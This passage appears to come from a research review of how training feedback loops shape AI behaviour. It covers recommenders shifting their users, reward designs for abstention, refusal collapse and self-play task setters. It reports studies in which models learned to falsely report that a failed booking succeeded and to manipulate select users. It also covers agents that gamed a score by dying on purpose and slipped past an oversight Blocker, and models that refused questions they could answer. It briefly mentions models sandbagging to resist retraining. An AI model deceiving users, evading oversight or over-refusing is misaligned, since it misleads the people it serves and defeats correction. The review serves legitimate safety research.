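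Something similar could happen to an assistant whose training covers only one conversation at a time. Suppose curt replies make struggling users leave. Training discourages curt replies because they get bad ratings within the conversation. But if the company gives several versions to separate groups of users and keeps the one with the best average rating a month later, it could choose a version that is curt only with struggling users, because those users would have left and would no longer count in the average.

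A different outer loop, used in place of population-based training to maximize total reward over several steps, also produced failures. The failures disappeared when this loop maximized reward over only one step, which supports the explanation. But population-based training sometimes failed even with one-step intervals. Krueger and colleagues suspect that it was also responding to a correlation, since an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step and is now benefiting from that.

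They checked this without any outer loop, using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards. Their agent usually repeated its previous move, so most of its cooperation followed cooperation (reward 0) and most of its defection followed defection (reward −0.5). Cooperating therefore had the higher average reward, even though defecting was better after either previous move. In 10 of 30 runs the agent kept cooperating most of the time. This required a particular starting memory and starting state; otherwise it always learned to defect.

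The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so if a learner makes its environment easier, a competitor benefits. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to near the level of ordinary learners, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and the shortest interval. It also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation.

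### The simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the reader clicks on something. Two updates follow:

loyalty of this reader type ← loyalty + 0.03 × interest in the article shown

interest in this article type ← interest + 0.003, then rescaled

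Loyal types of reader visit more often, so the site changes both who its readers are and what they like, whatever the training method. The audience typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps.

Population-based training made the network accurate sooner and made the audience and its interests change faster. Better predictions don't fully explain the faster change, because above 60% accuracy, networks trained this way changed their audience more than ordinary networks with the same accuracy. Below 60%, they changed it less, so only fairly capable learners seem to have exploited the incentive.

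Context swapping didn't work on the news site. The copies of the site grew different from each other, so what a network learned on one could be wrong for the next. Swapping mostly slowed ordinary learning and had little effect on the shift under population-based training. This is a serious limitation because real groups of users also differ.

### Passive loss and learned steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a way to measure how much of an improvement comes from a change in users. If φ is the old model, θ the new one, and D(φ) and D(θ) the users that each ends up with, then

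loss of θ on D(θ) = loss of θ on D(φ) + [loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ)]

The first term on the right measures how well the new model serves the old users, and the bracket measures the effect of having different users. In the language app, the pace chosen in round 20 would give the original learners an average loss of 1.24, worse than the 0.97 they started with. The average loss for the app's users in round 20 is 0.51. The change in users therefore contributes −0.73, which is larger than the total improvement of −0.46.

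Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call improving through the bracket "steering". But the language app never learned to drive users away, so you can't tell from the size of the bracket how the change came about. In passive loss, users leave because the service is poor, and training doesn't reward the model when they leave. In learned steering, training strengthens a behavior because it changes who stays or what they ask for. *Performative Power* (2022) makes a related distinction between fitting a model to past data and optimizing its results after people have reacted to it.

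An experiment could distinguish learned steering from users leaving because they are badly served. It would prevent departures from affecting later scores, for example by choosing between versions according to how well they serve a fixed sample of newcomers. Learned steering should then fade, while badly served users would keep leaving. Tests on finished models can show that refusals differ by type of user, but not which process caused the difference.

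A language model has learned to steer users, though only simulated ones. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's small Llama-3-8B model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one scenario, the model tries to book a ticket but the booking tool fails, which the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. It learned to claim that the booking had worked, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Talking the user out of the trip is close to hard-case avoidance, since the model gets rid of a request it can't fulfil.

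In another scenario, with a therapy chatbot, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from background details and behaved normally with everyone else. To drive away only its hard-to-help users, a system would likewise need to recognize them. But Williams and colleagues generated the opening situations in advance, so the model could not make later training easier by driving users away for good.

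### Leaving for a better provider

Users who leave a system can end up better off. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models several providers that each retrain on their current users, while users shift toward whichever provider serves them better. In this model, total loss, counted over all users with the providers they chose, never rises, and in stable outcomes each group of users usually has a single provider. If slow learners leave the language app for one that specializes in teaching them, both apps' averages improve and everybody learns more.

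The result can still be far from the best one. Dean and colleagues describe a case with two providers and three groups, which make up 45%, 45% and 10% of users and have ideal settings of 0, 1 and 5. In the best outcome, one provider chooses 0.5 for the two large groups and the other chooses 5, for an average loss of 0.225. Another stable outcome has one provider at 0 and the other at about 1.7, shared by the second and third groups. The average loss is then 1.31, and the small group's loss is 10.7. In their simulations, adding providers reduced total loss but left some groups worse off. The model can also include a "null learner" to represent going without any service, in which case leaving helps users only if having no service is better for them than using it.

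Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) reach a gloomier conclusion in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, partly because they instead measure how well each provider would serve the whole population, including people who never choose it. If at least half of users' choices follow habit instead of quality, a provider can become arbitrarily bad for everyone outside its own base, even when some model would serve everyone well. This matters for people who can't choose, such as employees whose company has picked one assistant.

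Their remedy is to let a provider train partly on rivals' answers to questions from the wider population. In a simulation using US census data, this raised one provider's accuracy from about 60% to 78%, almost as good as a model trained on everyone. As few as 50 such answers gave most of the benefit. If most rivals serve the whole population well, the provider can ask all of them. Otherwise, it needs to know which rivals to ask. The method does not help people whom every provider fails. Most of the models were also very simple.

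Many users of AI assistants have alternatives. In the survey *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), more than four in five respondents used at least two assistants. But the respondents were active users, so the sample would miss people who had given up on assistants altogether.

### From simulated users to real assistants

Whether real assistants lose users this way depends on how people react to bad service, which simulations have to assume. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) offers a rough check using data from Meta's assistant. A first-day thumbs-down rate 10 percentage points higher went with 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week, for example about a 48% chance instead of 50%. This is a correlation, and a thumbs-down doesn't show whether the request was hard. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that some users who leave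 a model come back, which would weaken the loop.

The records that developers train on also have gaps. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on cases with observed outcomes can undo the usual guarantee that repeated retraining converges. Missing feedback can make a system look better or worse than it is. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed language model that looked 34% good from user feedback and 83% good after correction, because people mostly respond when something breaks.

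Politeness can distort the record in the other direction, by making users who give up look satisfied in the training data. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, retrained a small shopping agent every night on attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. One version of the software that judged their reactions wrongly counted polite goodbyes, such as thanks for trying, as successes. In three of the five runs with that version, the agent almost stopped completing purchases after the first night. With a stricter version, four of five runs performed about as well as training on true outcomes for two weeks, but they had declined badly by day 60. The supply of tasks was fixed, so the experiment doesn't show users being driven away.

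*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) finds that a fairly small amount of real data is enough to stabilize retraining in language models that otherwise train on their own output, provided every relevant context stays represented. That condition fails if a whole group of users has left.

Simulated users are least reliable in the cases that matter most for this question. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared them with people in four countries on customer-service tasks. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks, overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, and were the poorest match for speakers of African-American and Indian English. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reports a more encouraging result: when simulated users were given detailed profiles, their ratings of assistants had a correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings. But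 it compared messages and ratings, and a simulator could match both without predicting which users quit.

Current users may also be a poor guide to the wider population. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a worst case in which an app's existing users behave as it predicts while the wider population does the opposite. To find out whether a real assistant is losing hard-to-help users, a company would have to follow everyone who tried it and learn whether those who left found better help elsewhere.

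## Training experiments in which a model may decline to answer

Researchers have also trained real language models that can decline to answer questions. These models usually learn to decline hard questions more often than easy ones, as intended. But in some experiments they also stopped answering questions they could easily get right, and a few ended up declining every question.

### Why developers reward "I don't know"

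Language models sometimes confidently state falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers encourage this by grading answers as only right or wrong. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing the year in which two countries signed a minor treaty. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. The model scores best by always guessing, like a student in an exam that doesn't deduct points for wrong answers.

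Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main existing benchmarks. They think adding new hallucination tests would achieve little while the best-known leaderboards still reward guessing. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala proposes giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error.

The proposed rule is meant to stop models from answering too much, which is still a common fault. But the same rule rewarded declining the hard cases in the ten-case example, so training models on it also shows whether they learn to decline hard cases.

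### Training with a neutral score for abstaining

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two rewards. The binary reward gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The ternary reward gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so by Chow's rule answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above one half. They trained two small models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, on a set of factual questions called CRAG, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents.

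The binary reward had the effect that Kalai and colleagues would predict. Before training, Llama with documents abstained on about 8% of CRAG questions. After training with the binary reward it abstained on 0.2%, and with the ternary reward on 24%. The results for Llama with documents were:

| | CRAG | NaturalQuestions | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, binary reward | 60.3% | 59.5% | 62.9% | 26.1% |
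| Right, ternary reward | 56.6% | 53.7% | 52.3% | 15.0% |
| Wrong, binary reward | 39.5% | 40.5% | 37.0% | 73.7% |
| Wrong, ternary reward | 19.4% | 24.9% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| Abstained, ternary reward | 24.0% | 21.4% | 32.8% | 69.1% |
| Share of right answers lost | 6% | 10% | 17% | 43% |

On CRAG, abstaining looks useful. For every 100 questions, the model gave 20 fewer wrong answers and only about four fewer right ones. On MuSiQue, where each question requires several linked facts, it abstained on more than two thirds of the questions and gave 43% fewer right answers than the binary version. That is still a net benefit if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, because the model also gave 58 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. But if a wrong answer does the user little harm, people with MuSiQue-style questions lost much more than people with CRAG-style ones. Some of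 the difference may be due to the model having trained only on CRAG.

Other results show that the model's abstentions depended on difficulty and didn't simply increase on all questions. During training, the model made several attempts at each question. Abstaining became more common over time on questions where every attempt was either wrong or an abstention, and rarer where at least one attempt was right. On test questions that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5% of the time, which gave up almost no right answers. Some versions trained only for accuracy were wrong on these questions nearly every time.

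Teaching abstention by imitation worked much less well. An older method called R-Tuning trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it got wrong in all of 256 attempts. When Wei and colleagues tested the resulting model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it abstained on 91% and solved 2%, while the original model solved 83%. The model trained with the ternary reward abstained on 3% and solved 85%. Abstention can therefore spread to questions the model could have answered, depending on the training method.

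### Changing the reward for abstaining

Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of −0.5 or 0.5 for abstaining instead of 0. On CRAG, the abstention rate rose from 15% at −0.5 to 24% at 0 and 34% at 0.5, while the share of correct answers fell from 58% to 57% and then 51%.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found a much more abrupt change in one of their models. They trained IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, adding "I don't know" to the four options. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and they varied the reward for abstaining:

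| Reward for abstaining | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering pays above a chance of | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 65% |
| Granite: right | 49% | 46% | 15% | 0% |
| Granite: abstained | 0% | 7% | 78% | 100% |
| Qwen: right | 61% | 60% | 56% | 48% |
| Qwen: abstained | 0% | 7% | 16% | 41% |

At −0.5, neither model had any reason to abstain, because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. The other columns are harder to explain by confidence alone. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite got 47% of the questions right and Qwen 68%. Answering everything would therefore earn Granite about −0.06 per question and Qwen 0.35. Granite abstained on most questions only in the two settings where answering everything would earn it less than refusing everything. For Qwen, answering everything would always earn more, though only slightly more at 0.3.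 The test set had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough, but the differences are large.

Granite could have earned slightly more by answering some questions than by refusing them all. The version trained with a reward of 0 for refusing answered about a fifth of the questions, getting 15% of the full set right and 6% wrong. Under the 0.3 reward, that behavior would have earned 0.32 per question, compared with 0.30 for refusing everything. The reward therefore barely distinguished a selective model from one that refused everything.

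Jha and colleagues also found that training failed to make Granite abstain on open-ended math problems. The model initially said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time, so training had almost no abstentions to reinforce, and the rate stayed at zero. To fix this, they first trained the model on medical questions with 30% of the answers replaced at random by "I don't know". After further training on the math problems with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, it abstained on 39% of them and got 35% right. Without the medical training, and with a reward of −0.25, Granite had got 66% right. Teaching the model to abstain seems to have kept it from learning to solve many of the problems.

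### How a penalty can lead to refusing everything

Chow's rule describes the best decision for each question, but training doesn't necessarily teach a model to make that decision. Che and colleagues explain how training can push a model from declining some questions to declining all of them, and why a common safeguard doesn't prevent this.

Suppose a model has a 25% chance of being right on four out of five training questions and a 95% chance on the rest. A correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −4.5, so answering is better than refusing only when the chance of being right is above 82%. Answering a hard question then scores −3.1 on average, and answering an easy one scores 0.7. The best policy is to answer the easy questions and refuse the rest, which scores about 0.15 per question over the whole set.

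A model that learned about each question separately would arrive at this policy. But a language model uses many of the same parameters for every question, so training it to answer fewer hard questions can also make it less willing to answer easy ones. If it can't yet tell them apart well, the average result of answering, about −2.4, affects its behavior more than the gain from the easy questions does.

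Che and colleagues identify three conditions that this collapse requires:

- Answering everything loses points on average.
- The model decides whether to answer using a confidence signal that all questions share and that has a limited range. The shared part carries the push from hard questions over to easy ones, and the limited range makes it slow for the model to raise the easy ones back up.
- Refusing is an action that the model takes during training, not a rule that somebody applies to its answers afterwards.

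In the class of models they analyze, removing any one of these prevents the collapse.

Developers usually add a term to the training objective that penalizes the model for drifting away from its original behavior. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. This anchor looks as if it should stop a model that originally answered nearly everything from refusing everything. For a single question, however, the combined push on the model's willingness to answer is

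P(1 − P) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

Here P is the probability of answering, v is the log-odds of answering, v₀ is the starting value of v, m is the average score from answering, and β is the strength of the anchor. The first term in the bracket comes from the reward, and the second comes from the anchor, which pulls v back toward v₀.

Both terms are multiplied by P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. The reward has less effect because a model that rarely answers is rarely rewarded for being right. The anchor, which should pull the model back, also weakens when the model almost always refuses, because a small change in its log-odds then barely changes how often it answers.

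The anchor also penalizes refusing everything only modestly. For a model that started out answering 88% of questions, the total penalty is about 2.1 times β, or at most about 0.1 at the strengths developers typically use, while in the example refusing everything would improve the average reward by about 2. Che and colleagues note that measuring the KL divergence in the opposite direction would keep the model answering some questions, but this isn't usually done.

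A developer watching only the reward would see nothing wrong. In the example, a model that answers everything earns −2.4 per question, one that refuses everything earns 0, and the best possible policy earns 0.15. Refusing everything achieves 94% of the possible improvement. Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the average reward rises toward zero, with the gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. This looks like an ordinary learning curve with diminishing returns, so the developer would have to record coverage separately to see the problem.

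Group-normalised reward speeds up the collapse while the model still gives several answers per group, so that the remaining loss shrinks like 1/t² instead of 1/t. Once answers become rare, the effective penalty becomes 1. On questions with a 50% to 82% chance of success, the faster collapse pushes the model to refuse, while the effective penalty of 1 pushes it to answer. The model can settle in between, answering at a rate that depends on the number of attempts per group and no longer on the chosen penalty. Some developers discard groups in which every attempt earned the same reward and draw new ones, but this doesn't reduce the drift per attempt.

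### Models that refused questions they could answer

Che and colleagues tested this with short factual questions on two sizes of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. In 80% of the training questions, the model's chance of being right was between 15% and 35%, and in the other 20% it was at least 90%. The model had to begin each response with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read its exact probability of answering. They didn't use group normalisation, so that could not have caused a collapse.

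The researchers then tested the models on 500 new questions of the easy kind. In all three runs of the smaller model, the median probability of answering fell from nearly 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, and was below 0.002% after 8,000 steps. The model retained the ability to answer these questions, getting 94 to 97% of them right when the researchers forced it to answer.

To find the cause, the researchers repeated each run without the reward signal from the hard questions, keeping everything else the same. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at essentially 100%. They also measured the remaining training pressure on the collapsed model. It was zero from the reward and nearly zero from the anchor, as the theory predicts.

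The 7-billion-parameter model started out more cautious, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when it had the option to refuse. Its probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered, which is consistent with the theory that the collapse is very long but not permanent. By the end, the median was back at 100%, but the average was only 65%, so the model still refused many easy questions. This was a single run, and a developer with a smaller budget would have stopped long before the recovery.

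The experiments show that the collapse can happen, but they don't show that it is common. Che and colleagues chose the mixture of questions so that answering everything would lose points, and they used models from only one family. They didn't test refusals written in ordinary prose. Wei and colleagues used the ternary reward and saw no collapse. Che and colleagues think this is because the training questions weren't hard enough on average. That explanation fits Llama with documents, which got 60% right when it answered everything. It fits Qwen without documents less well. Even after training with the binary reward, that model got only 35% of CRAG questions right, below the 50% needed for answering everything to gain points. Yet with the ternary reward it abstained on 66% of the questions and still got 25% right. If its training questions were as hard as the test questions, the model stayed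 selective even though answering everything lost points. The other conditions for collapse may not hold for every model.

Losing points by answering everything is not unusual, though. On AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test that uses the +1/−1/0 rule, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero when the test launched in 2025. Che and colleagues infer that training the others with this rule would at first have pushed them toward refusing. Their inference assumes that each model refuses whenever its confidence falls below a sharp cut-off. Newer models may also score better.

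### Answering every question and reporting confidence

The repair that Che and colleagues propose takes refusal out of training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its score is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term, known as the Brier score, is best on average when c equals the model's true chance of being right. After training, the developer withholds any answer whose confidence is below the threshold, such as 82%. A model that always answers keeps receiving information about whether it was right, so training can correct a confidence that has fallen too low.

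The weight α has to be greater than 1. Without the first term, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% confidence would earn 0.79 points on average. It could earn a full point by always giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence, so it would gain by getting worse at hard questions. With α set to 2, trying to answer correctly and reporting 30% confidence earns 1.39 points on average, while deliberately answering wrong still earns 1.

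Che and colleagues trained the same two models this way. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The larger model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy, again in a single run. In these tests, a small add-on component estimated confidence from the model's internal state. It isn't clear that a model would do as well if it had to state its confidence in words.

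Davidov and colleagues also keep refusal out of the model's own training. In their method for stopping partway through an answer, a small separate network estimates the chance of success while the model itself stays unchanged. This separation also makes hard-case avoidance easier to detect, because a developer can let the model finish the answers the method would have stopped and count how many were right.

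### Paying more for abstaining on harder questions

Two other designs keep abstention as an action but vary the reward for it. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the ternary reward and adds 1 − 2p to the training score of each abstention, where p is the share of right answers among the model's non-abstaining attempts at the same question. This adds 1 if every answer was wrong and subtracts 1 if every answer was right.

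Suppose one of eight attempts is right, five are wrong and two are abstentions. Ordinary group normalisation gives each abstention a score of about 0.7. TIAR adds another 0.7, which doubles the incentive to abstain. TIAR's correction is zero when half the answers are right, so it changes the strength of the incentive but leaves the threshold at one half. Pan and colleagues apply the correction after normalisation because changing the reward directly also lowered the scores of right answers to hard questions, and accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

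TIAR showed little clear benefit over the plain ternary reward on AbstentionBench, a collection of tests. It did better on 17 of 31 datasets, and average accuracy was almost the same. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference could easily be chance. Many of the questions are unanswerable because they contain a false premise or leave out necessary information, and abstaining on those is different from declining a question that is merely hard.

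Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, worked with agents that search Wikipedia over several steps before answering. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Their method, AWA-RL, first estimates the chance p of answering each question correctly, using a version of the agent that never abstains. The basic reward for abstaining is then

1 − p^γ

where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1 and very small values of p are raised to 0.05. With γ at 0.2, abstaining earns 0.37 when the chance of success is 10% but only 0.02 when it is 90%. Answering pays when the chance is above about 25%, compared with 50% when γ is 1.

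AWA-RL also penalizes excess refusal. In each training batch, it compares the agent's refusal rate with the rate expected from the difficulty estimates. The reward for refusing falls if the agent refuses more often than expected, toward −1 in the extreme case, and rises if it refuses less often. The ternary reward and TIAR both lack this direct check on coverage.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B without first showing it examples of successful searches. When they gave it a fixed reward of only 0.05 for refusing, it refused 99.9% of questions. With a reward of zero, it refused 1.7% and got 49% right. They attribute the high refusal rate to "lazy refusal", since refusing is much easier than carrying out a search with many steps.

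Group normalisation probably contributed too. Training used 16 attempts per question. In a group with 15 wrong answers and one refusal, the refusal gets a normalised score of about +3.9, even though its reward was only 0.05. A single right answer among 15 wrong ones gets the same score. In a group with one right answer, one refusal and 14 wrong answers, the refusal scores about −0.06, so training hardly discourages it. An agent that starts refusing this often also gets little practice at searching, and never learns that it could have answered about half the questions.

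Showing the model 5,000 successful searches beforehand prevented the total collapse. With this preparation and γ at 0.2, the model trained with AWA-RL refused 19% of questions. Compared with training that gave no reward for refusing, right answers fell only from 55% to 53%, while wrong answers fell from about 44% to 28%. A fixed refusal reward of 0.2 produced a similar success rate on attempted questions, but the model answered only 49% of all questions correctly.

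TIAR and AWA-RL increase the reward for declining a hard case. In one sense this is the reverse of case-mix adjustment, which reduces the penalty for failing at one. It suits a search agent whose false answers could mislead people, but it also makes the quality of service depend on what the model already does well. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method could lead to more refusals on topics related to minority cultures or less widely used languages, where models tend to be weaker. Their penalty for excess refusal wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because it compares overall rates and the difficulty estimates already predict more refusals on those topics.

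### How far this applies to delayed outcomes

These experiments are good evidence that language models can learn from a reward alone to decline to answer based on difficulty. They are only indirect evidence about systems that train on delayed outcomes, because in each experiment the trainer could check an answer almost at once and the researchers deliberately gave the model a way to abstain. A tutoring company that trains on exam results would have to wait for those results, and it might not intend to reward refusals.

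Delayed feedback could make selective avoidance harder to learn. The models in these experiments learned which questions to decline by attempting them repeatedly and seeing which attempts failed. A tutoring model that gets only one attempt per learner and a noisy exam result months later might not learn which learners are hard to help.

Penalizing bad outcomes could make a system more reluctant in general, even if it never identifies the hard cases. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the model answered fewer easy questions because bad results on other questions lowered its overall willingness to answer. The same thing could happen if a company penalizes bad outcomes so heavily that the average case loses points. Nobody has shown this with outcomes that take months to arrive.

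The experiments also score each abstention without tracking what the person asking does next, so they can't fully distinguish avoidance from justified abstention.

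## Experiments in which agents choose their tasks or training surroundings

In the experiments on abstention, researchers chose the questions and the model could only answer or decline. Other agents have some influence over which level of a game they play, which problems they practice on, or which jobs they apply for. One game-playing agent learned to avoid a harder level. Developers of systems that set their own training tasks have mostly designed the rewards to prevent such avoidance, and those systems tend to go wrong in other ways.

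### An agent that stayed on the easy level

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and earns points for eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes how agents trained on the score learn to get themselves killed on Level 1. Dying at the right moment makes the agent repeat part of that level, where it earns more than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

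Suppose an agent earns 1,000 points by dying in time to replay part of Level 1, but only 200 on Level 2 before it dies there. Training therefore reinforces dying in time for the replay. With enough practice the agent might earn 1,500 points on Level 2, but it never gets that practice, because each early attempt earns 800 points less than the replay. Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum, meaning that small changes in behavior lower the score even though a large change would raise it. No user went without help because the agent avoided Level 2, but its score improved while it failed to learn the rest of the game. This agent died only because dying raised its score, whereas models might also underperform on purpose to resist being retrained.

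Saunders and colleagues tried to stop this as part of a study of human oversight. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched the agent and blocked any move about to get it killed on Level 1. The agent received a penalty for attempting such a move. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over.

Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker probably missed this because the position looked unlike its training examples. The death rate climbed almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without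 oversight. The agent still gained from any death the Blocker missed, because replaying Level 1 earned more points.

They also tried replacing the blocking with a penalty for dying that was larger than anything the agent could gain. This made deaths rarer too, but the rate didn't seem to be heading toward zero.

### Paying an agent to set itself useful tasks

An agent that sets its own training tasks could get stuck in a similar way, by choosing tasks it can already do. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, avoided this by training two versions of an agent, Alice and Bob, with opposing rewards. Alice sets a task by doing it, for example by walking through a maze and switching on a light. Bob must then either undo what Alice did or repeat it. If t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps they take, the rewards are

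Alice: γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

Bob: −γ × t_B

where γ is a scaling constant. If Bob fails, t_B counts as all the steps left in the episode.

With γ at 1 and a limit of 30 steps, Alice earns nothing if she walks three steps and Bob needs three to walk back. If she does something in five steps that Bob can't undo, he uses up the remaining 25 and she earns 25 − 5 = 20. If it takes her 12 steps, she earns only 18 − 12 = 6. Alice therefore does best by finding the simplest task that Bob can't yet do.

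Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that, in small and fully predictable environments, no task stays neglected once neither Alice nor Bob can do better against the other. If Bob were still slow at some task, either Alice would already be setting it and Bob could earn more by getting faster, or Alice could earn more by starting to set it. They also tested an Alice that moved at random in a hallway with 25 positions. This helped Bob at first but later held Bob back, because the random Alice never set a long walk.

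*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. A single model writes small programming tasks, such as predicting what a Python program will output, and then tries to solve them. Running the program gives the correct answer. The model's reward for setting a task is 0 if it always or never solves the task, and otherwise 1 minus its success rate. It loses a point for an invalid task.

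The table compares this rule with two simpler ones, assuming eight attempts at each task.

| Chance of solving the task | 100% | 90% | 30% | 1% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter paid for solved attempts | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Setter paid for failed attempts | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Same, but 0 if always or never solved | 0 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0 |

A setter rewarded for solved attempts would do best with tasks like adding 1 and 1, and one rewarded for failed attempts would do best with impossible tasks. Neither kind of task teaches the solver anything, because every attempt gets the same result. Under the rule that Zhao and colleagues use, the setter's average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, where p is the solver's chance of success, and it is highest when p is about 0.26. A hard case from the ten-case example, with a 0.3 chance of success, gives the setter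 more than six times the reward of an easy one.

This reverses the incentive in Road Runner. It works because the model's reward for solving tasks is separate and reinforces its answers, not its choice of task. The setter still has little reason to propose the hardest tasks until the solver improves, because a task that the solver manages 1% of the time earns only 0.07.

Rewarding the setter for difficulty may matter less in practice than one would expect from the table. *CompassPlay* (2026) compares the difficulty reward from Zhao and colleagues with a version in which the setter receives no reward. After 200 training steps, results with the difficulty reward were slightly better on coding tests (56.9% against 55.0%) but not on math tests (47.7% against 48.0%). However, there was only one run without the reward, and 200 steps may be too few for a setter to drift toward easy tasks.

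### How task-setters go wrong

A second experiment in *CompassPlay* did produce a strong drift toward familiar tasks. It involved proving theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The setter saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one. The setter earned a higher reward if training on the new theorem would change the solver in a similar direction to training on the old one. It could easily achieve this by copying the old theorem and renaming its variables. By the 75th round, 96% of the new theorems that qualified for a reward were near-copies. These weren't trivial, since theorems that the solver proved on every attempt earned nothing. When the setter was rewarded for difficulty instead, the share of near-copies fell below 1%. Multiplying the original reward by a measure of novelty also suppressed the copying.

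Setters rewarded for difficulty can learn to make tasks convoluted. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a setter and a solver for much longer than earlier studies had, aiming to prove about 3,300 target theorems. The setter earned more reward for new theorems that the solver rarely proved, and none for those the solver never proved or found relatively easy. Over time, the setter's theorems became long and convoluted. More than 80% had conclusions that joined several alternatives with "or", compared with under 10% of the targets. The setter produced more theorems suitable for training this way, but the solver was on course to prove fewer targets (65.5%, against 67.1% with the remedy below).

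Their remedy is a "Guide", a copy of the original model that scores each new theorem on how clear it is and how relevant it is to an unsolved target. With the Guide, the solver eventually proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning had never solved, although it also made about twice as many attempts. Leaving the setter untrained worked less well, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorems that setter could write. The setter also needs a solver whose results vary. With one training method, the solver came to prove most theorems either always or never. The setter gets no reward in either case, so the setter stopped learning.

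A setter can also drift toward tasks with no definite answer. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a model write Python programs and predict their output. Normally a program entered the training set only if it ran and gave the same output twice. Without this filter, the training set filled with programs whose output could vary for reasons the solver couldn't predict, and accuracy fell from about 14% before training to below 1%. With the filter, accuracy rose to between 67% and 71% with each of three combinations of rewards. When the researchers repeated the test in a simple language in which every program has one definite output, removing the filter caused no collapse as long as they checked the solver's answers against the true output, although the solver didn't clearly improve either.

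Some systems have no true answers to check against. R-Zero, for example, relies on how often the solver agrees with itself. As *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) sets out, its setter earns

1 − 2 × |m − ½|

where m is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. A question earns the most when m is one half. If the solver gives the same wrong answer every time, the question earns nothing, just like one that the solver always gets right. The setter therefore has no reason to ask about the solver's most confident mistakes, which comes close to hard-case avoidance. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes this weakness and proposes rewarding questions on which several solvers disagree. This raised scores on competition math by an average of 1.34 points. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) adds that R-Zero produces invalid questions and reworded versions of the same problem,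 and that early gains from this kind of training can reverse.

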